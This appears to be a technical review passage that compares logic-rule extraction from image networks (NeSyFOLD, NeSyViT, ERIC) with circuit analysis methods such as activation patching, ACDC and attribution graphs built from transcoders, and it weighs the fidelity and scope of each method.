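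Absence rules arise because a token's attention weights always add up to 1. For example, one feature in the first layer responds to the end of web addresses, when "com" follows an earlier "://". The token "://" has an attention score of 0.079 and a value score of 0.119, while "twitter" has scores of 0.097 and −0.007. Suppose every feature has an activation of 5, and there is one other token with scores of 0. Without "twitter", the weight of "://" is 0.88 and the result is 0.52. With "twitter", the weight falls to 0.37 and the result to 0.20. Most of the drop in the result happens because "twitter" takes attention away from "://", and the negative value score accounts for only 0.02 of it.

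This is a default with an exception. Friedman and colleagues do not write logic programs, but one could express the behaviour roughly as

```
on(T) :- token(T,'com'), earlier(S,T), token(S,'://'), not ab1(T).
ab1(T) :- earlier(S,T), token(S,'twitter').
```

FOLD-SE-M could not produce this program from a table of activations, because the program relates two positions, S and T. The exception in the program is stricter than the one in the network, where "twitter" lowers the activation but may not bring it to zero.

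The example also suggests that naming a unit from the inputs that activate it most can miss the inputs that suppress it. The strongest examples for this feature are web addresses, and nothing in them indicates that "twitter" suppresses it. For the same reason, the labelling step in NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT can't reveal which objects keep a unit off.

### How well the rules predict the features

There are about 600 million pairs of input features. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by using a small set of texts to estimate each pair's influence. The rules predict that the output feature is active if any of the top pairs occurs in the text.

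About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Predictions were better in the early layers than in the later ones, which also needed more rules. However, the test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that did not activate it at all, leaving out weak activations and near misses. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that reducing each activation to on or off may discard useful information.

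Absence rules were common. Across all layers, most features with a skip-gram rule also had at least one input feature that could suppress them by drawing attention away. For the first layer, the paper's figure is over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. In ordinary text, the suppressing feature was present in 5 to 25% of the cases where the skip-gram rule applied. Friedman and colleagues also tested the effect in the first layer by inserting the suppressing word up to four times at the start of a text, and the activation fell further with each copy.

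They found only a few examples of counting rules. They also assume that the same input feature determines both where a head attends and what information it takes from that position. This assumption fails for a head that attends to the previous word because of its position and then responds to the word's meaning.

In the 1995 classification, this is a decompositional method, and it has the old problem that the rule sets become very large. At 100 rules per feature, describing all the features in all 144 heads would take about 29 million rules. Those rules would still leave out the layers between the heads and would not explain how the features lead to the next word. NeSyViT's program for classifying ten kinds of room has about ten rules and produces the final class, but it does not describe what happens inside the transformer.

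For images, one could combine rule extraction with sparse autoencoders by giving FOLD-SE-M a table of autoencoder features from a frozen vision transformer. If the last column held the transformer's outputs, the rules would describe a network that had not been retrained, and one could measure their fidelity. The table would have up to 49,152 columns, with hundreds of features active for every patch, so the programs would probably be much longer than NeSyViT's.

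Probes could supply the columns instead. Training one probe for beds, one for bathtubs and so on would fix the names of the predicates before FOLD-SE-M generated any rules. The resulting program might be both readable and accurate, but its predicates would be concepts a person chose, and the transformer might reach the same answers without using them.

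## How does rule extraction compare with circuit analysis?

Circuit analysis is the search for connected components that together carry out a computation. Sawant and Krejčí describe it as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal against the network's behaviour, for example by changing a part and observing the output. If the test fails, they revise the proposal and repeat the cycle. Rule extraction also divides a network into parts and labels them, but the work on NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT does not include this kind of test.

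### Testing a circuit by patching

One well-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others stop the model from attending to the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name into the output.

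The standard test of such a claim is activation patching. Researchers run the model on the original sentence and on a corrupted version with different names. They then rerun the original, replacing one head's activation with the one from the corrupted run. If the model becomes less confident in "Mary", the head carried information about the names. Researchers can also test for specific changes that the proposed circuit implies. For example, disabling the heads that suppress the repeated name should make "John" a more likely answer.

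ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates the search for circuits. It starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time and deleting those that hardly affect the output. According to Sawant and Krejčí, it rediscovered the circuit for Mary and John without human help. Running the model again for every connection takes a lot of compute, so newer methods estimate the importance of all connections from one forward and one backward pass. This is faster but gives less reliable causal evidence.

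Patching has weaknesses too. In a task about comparing years, the circuit that researchers found changed substantially depending on whether the corrupted year ended in "00" or "01". Networks also contain redundant components. In one study, removing the strongest induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in a text, barely reduced accuracy because weaker induction heads took over. A component can therefore contribute to a computation even if removing it changes nothing. Similarly, switching off a tree filter in VGG16 may understate its contribution when other filters in the layer also respond to trees.

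### Curves and cars in an image network

Researchers found some of the first detailed circuits in image networks. *Zoom In* (2020) describes how a network detects a car from its wheels and windows, and a dog's head from its eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

*Curve Detectors* is a detailed study of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. It reports that each neuron prefers curves of one orientation, ignores brightness, texture and colour, and responds at only about 10% of positions. Together the neurons cover all orientations.

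*Curve Circuits* (2021) then tested whether people understood how the network computes these responses. The researchers read the algorithm from the network's weights, built a new set of curve neurons by hand, and compared them with the originals on artificial curves. The handmade neurons responded approximately like the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence for the researchers' description of the algorithm, because a serious mistake in it would probably have made the handmade neurons behave differently. The description covers only an early step in the classification, though, and doesn't show how the network gets from curves to a class.

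A logic program could express part of the car circuit as `car(X) :- wheel(X), window(X)`. But a convolutional filter has a separate weight for each position in its grid, so it can respond to windows above wheels and ignore wheels above windows. The circuit keeps this spatial relation, whereas NeSyFOLD discards it when it reduces each feature map to one number.

### How an attribution graph works

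Recent research on language models traces features instead of whole attention heads. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this by replacing the model's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers with a transcoder, a second network that learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. MLP layers process each token separately and contain many polysemantic neurons. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the network's activations at one point, a transcoder imitates a step of the network's computation.

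In their version, the features of one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers:

```
features(k) = JumpReLU( E(k) · x(k) )

imitated output(n) = Σ_{k ≤ n} D(k→n) · features(k)
```

Here x(k) is the model's internal state at layer *k*, E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to 0. Training brings the imitated outputs close to the real ones and penalises feature activity. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. On average, 235 of them are active per token.

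To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They add the exact difference between the real and imitated outputs back into each layer, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values the original model had for that prompt. The input to each feature is then a simple sum:

```
input to feature t = Σ_s activation(s) · weight(s→t)
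```

An attribution graph shows each term of such a sum as an arrow from one node to another. In the invented example below, the receiving feature promotes the word "Austin".

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 3.5 |

If researchers reverse the activation of "Texas" to −4, the total falls to −0.5, so the graph predicts that the "Austin" feature will turn off. They can test this prediction by making the same change in the original model.

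Real graphs can have millions of arrows even for short prompts. Pruning with the default settings reduces the number of nodes about tenfold, but the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group related ones by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also shows a shortcut alongside this two-step path.

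Lindsey and colleagues grouped and labeled the features before testing them. Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, as the graph predicted. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is more convincing than suppression alone, because damaging the model would be unlikely to make it answer with the capital of California. A comparable test for NeSyFOLD would change the activations of the bed and bathtub filters in the original network and check whether its answer changes from "bedroom" to "bathroom".

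Some of the other checks are weaker than they may seem. The technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer necessarily match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the layers that gave the largest effect. The published cases are also selected successes, and the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried.

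### How far each substitute agrees with the original

In rule extraction, researchers study an extracted program in place of the network, and in circuit analysis they study a replacement model. Either way, their conclusions hold for the network only as far as the substitute agrees with it.

The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model, run without error nodes or fixed attention, predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with a confidence below 80%, which excluded the easy cases and all of the original's mistakes. The 50% is therefore also the replacement's accuracy on these prompts, and it doesn't measure whether the replacement reproduces the original's errors. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku may agree with its original less often, since its transcoder had a reconstruction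 error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model for its prompt, but only because the error nodes make up the difference, so this agreement is not evidence that the two work in the same way. A better test is to make the same change in both and compare the effects. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

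In a separate test, Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influenced another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a useful but imperfect guide to which connections matter. Both tests compare mechanisms, whereas the fidelity figures for NeSyFOLD measure only how often the rules give the same answer as the network.

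### Whole tasks and single prompts

A NeSyViT program applies to every image in its task, including unexamined ones, whereas the graph for Dallas applies to one prompt. A prompt with another city or different wording needs a new graph, and researchers can't assume that it will contain the same features. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active for all twelve.

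However, the graph covers more of the computation. It traces the prompt through several intermediate steps, whereas the rule "bedroom if the bed unit is on" describes only what happens after the network has done most of its computation.

Circuits can cover a whole task if the task is narrow enough. Ameisen and colleagues studied all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features respond to a particular pair of final digits. For example, one responds to 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Other features estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95.

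The study also explains why the model needs intermediate steps. A feature that turns on when a weighted sum is high enough can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. If it is on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of additions have the same total input. The model therefore first detects particular combinations and then combines the results. A rule that used only the "sum is 5" unit would leave out this part of the algorithm.

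Rules have an advantage when the absence of a feature matters. One of NeSyViT's programs for three kinds of room consists entirely of conditions that require a unit to be off. An attribution graph normally includes only active features, so it would omit these conditions. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied why models invent facts. Suppressed "can't answer" features were an important part of the explanation, but the researchers found them only by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

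Attribution graphs also don't explain why a model attends to some tokens and not others. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked option B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. This would be a serious gap for a vision transformer, whose CLS token gets all its information about the image through attention.

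Both methods can mislabel what a part of the network detects. Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature detected sums ending in 5 when it actually detected "6 plus 9", because both labels fitted the examples they had looked at. They could correct the mistake by checking every possible addition, but that kind of check is impossible for a feature that responds to photographs of bedrooms.

Researchers have since extended the method to images, although the graphs remain local. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that accepts pictures and text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit for a given prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to a model that generates images by gradually removing noise. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one layer, position and denoising step, not a whole image.

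Other papers try to reduce the manual work or make the claims easier to refute. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related nodes automatically. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies whether models plan rhymes. To count as planning, a model must represent the later word before writing it, and that representation must affect what the model writes. A claim that `bed1` explains a classification could be held to similar conditions.

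### ERIC's chain of rules

The chain of rules that Townsend and colleagues extracted from several layers with ERIC comes closest to combining the two approaches. It has intermediate steps, as a circuit does, and applies to every image, as a NeSyFOLD program does. However, using several layers lowered accuracy and made the program larger.

ERIC learns its rules from which filters tend to be on together, without using the weights between them. Suppose a rule predicts a building filter in layer 13 from a window filter in layer 12. The rule could be accurate even if the weights between these filters are close to zero, because other layer 12 filters that respond to the same images might switch the building filter on. Researchers could look up the weights for every condition in such a rule, because layer 13 of VGG16 takes its input directly from layer 12. They could also switch off the window filter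 and check whether the building filter responds less, but Townsend and colleagues don't report either check.

Ameisen and colleagues had the opposite problem when they tried to describe connections that hold for all prompts. Two features can have a large weight between them but never be active together, in which case the weight has no effect. They therefore combined weights with activity:

```
adjusted weight(i→j) = weight(i→j) · mean(a_i · a_j) / mean(a_j)
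```

where a_i and a_j are the activations of the two features. The result is 0 if the features are never active together, however large the weight, and also if the weight is 0, however often they are active together. Many more of the remaining connections made sense. But the formula misses inhibition, because a feature that always keeps another one off is never active together with it. This would remove exactly the connections that a logic program expresses with `not`.

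### Decision boundary or algorithm?

Sawant and Krejčí argue that extracted rules often approximate a network's decision boundary, the line between inputs that receive different classes, rather than the computation behind it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the algorithm the network carries out, while those who extract rules often ask whether a short program can summarise the network's behaviour. Sawant and Krejčí conclude that the two approaches are complementary.

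The argument applies to NeSyFOLD with ordinary training when someone uses the rules to explain the original VGG16. The rule program replaces several layers that work differently, and its fidelity measures how closely it approximates their decisions.

When NeSyViT classifies a photograph, its rules are the last step of the algorithm, so they describe a very small part of the computation exactly. They don't approximate the original network's boundary, because NeSyViT retrains the transformer and removes the original classification head. Sawant and Krejčí nonetheless write that NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT both approximate the boundary of "an already-trained network".

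The two approaches could be combined by using rules to describe the step from units to classes, and circuit analysis to investigate what turns the units on. NeSyViT's units are well suited to this, because the input to each is a weighted sum of the numbers in the CLS state. Researchers could train transcoders on the retrained transformer and trace a graph backwards from `bed1`, much as *DifFRACT* traces single features. If the main paths began at features for pillows and headboards, and suppressing those features turned the unit off, the label would have much better support. If the paths began at features for wallpaper and carpets, the unit would probably be a bedroom detector.

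Computing power should not be a major obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for a language model with 2 billion weights would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. NeSyViT's transformer is less than a twentieth the size of that language model. The frozen attention patterns are a more serious limitation, and each graph would explain only one photograph.

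Circuit analysis has been used on much larger models than rule extraction has. *ADAG* (2026), which automatically describes attribution graphs, includes results for Qwen3 32B, a language model with about 230 times as many weights as VGG16. Sawant and Krejčí also mention sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet and a study that found linear directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such a direction resembles a probe, because it turns the model's activations into a single number for one concept. But Sawant and Krejčí caution that most detailed circuit analyses still concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests.

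The table compares the four approaches. The column on rules refers to NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT.

| | Rules | Probes | Sparse autoencoders | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is explained | The last step, from units to a class, for all images in a small task | Whether a layer contains one chosen piece of information | Which features a layer represents | Several steps towards an output, often for one prompt or behaviour |
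| Is the network altered? | Yes, rules replace its last layers, and the most accurate versions also retrain it | No | No, except temporarily in tests | No, except temporarily in tests |
| Labels needed | Classes for training, outlined objects for naming units | Examples with and without the concept | None for training, but people or language models name the features | None for training transcoders, but people choose prompts and usually name and group features |
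| Causal evidence | None for the original network; in the extracted model, the rules decide by design | None from the probe alone | Switching features off changes the network's answers | Patching or suppressing components changes the output, often as predicted |
| Largest models reached | VGG16, 138 million weights | Claude Sonnet 4.5, if linear directions count as probes | Claude 3 Sonnet, size not published | Qwen3 32B, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size is not published |
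| Form of output | A short logic program | A probability for one concept | A list of active features with strengths | A graph of components and their effects on one another |
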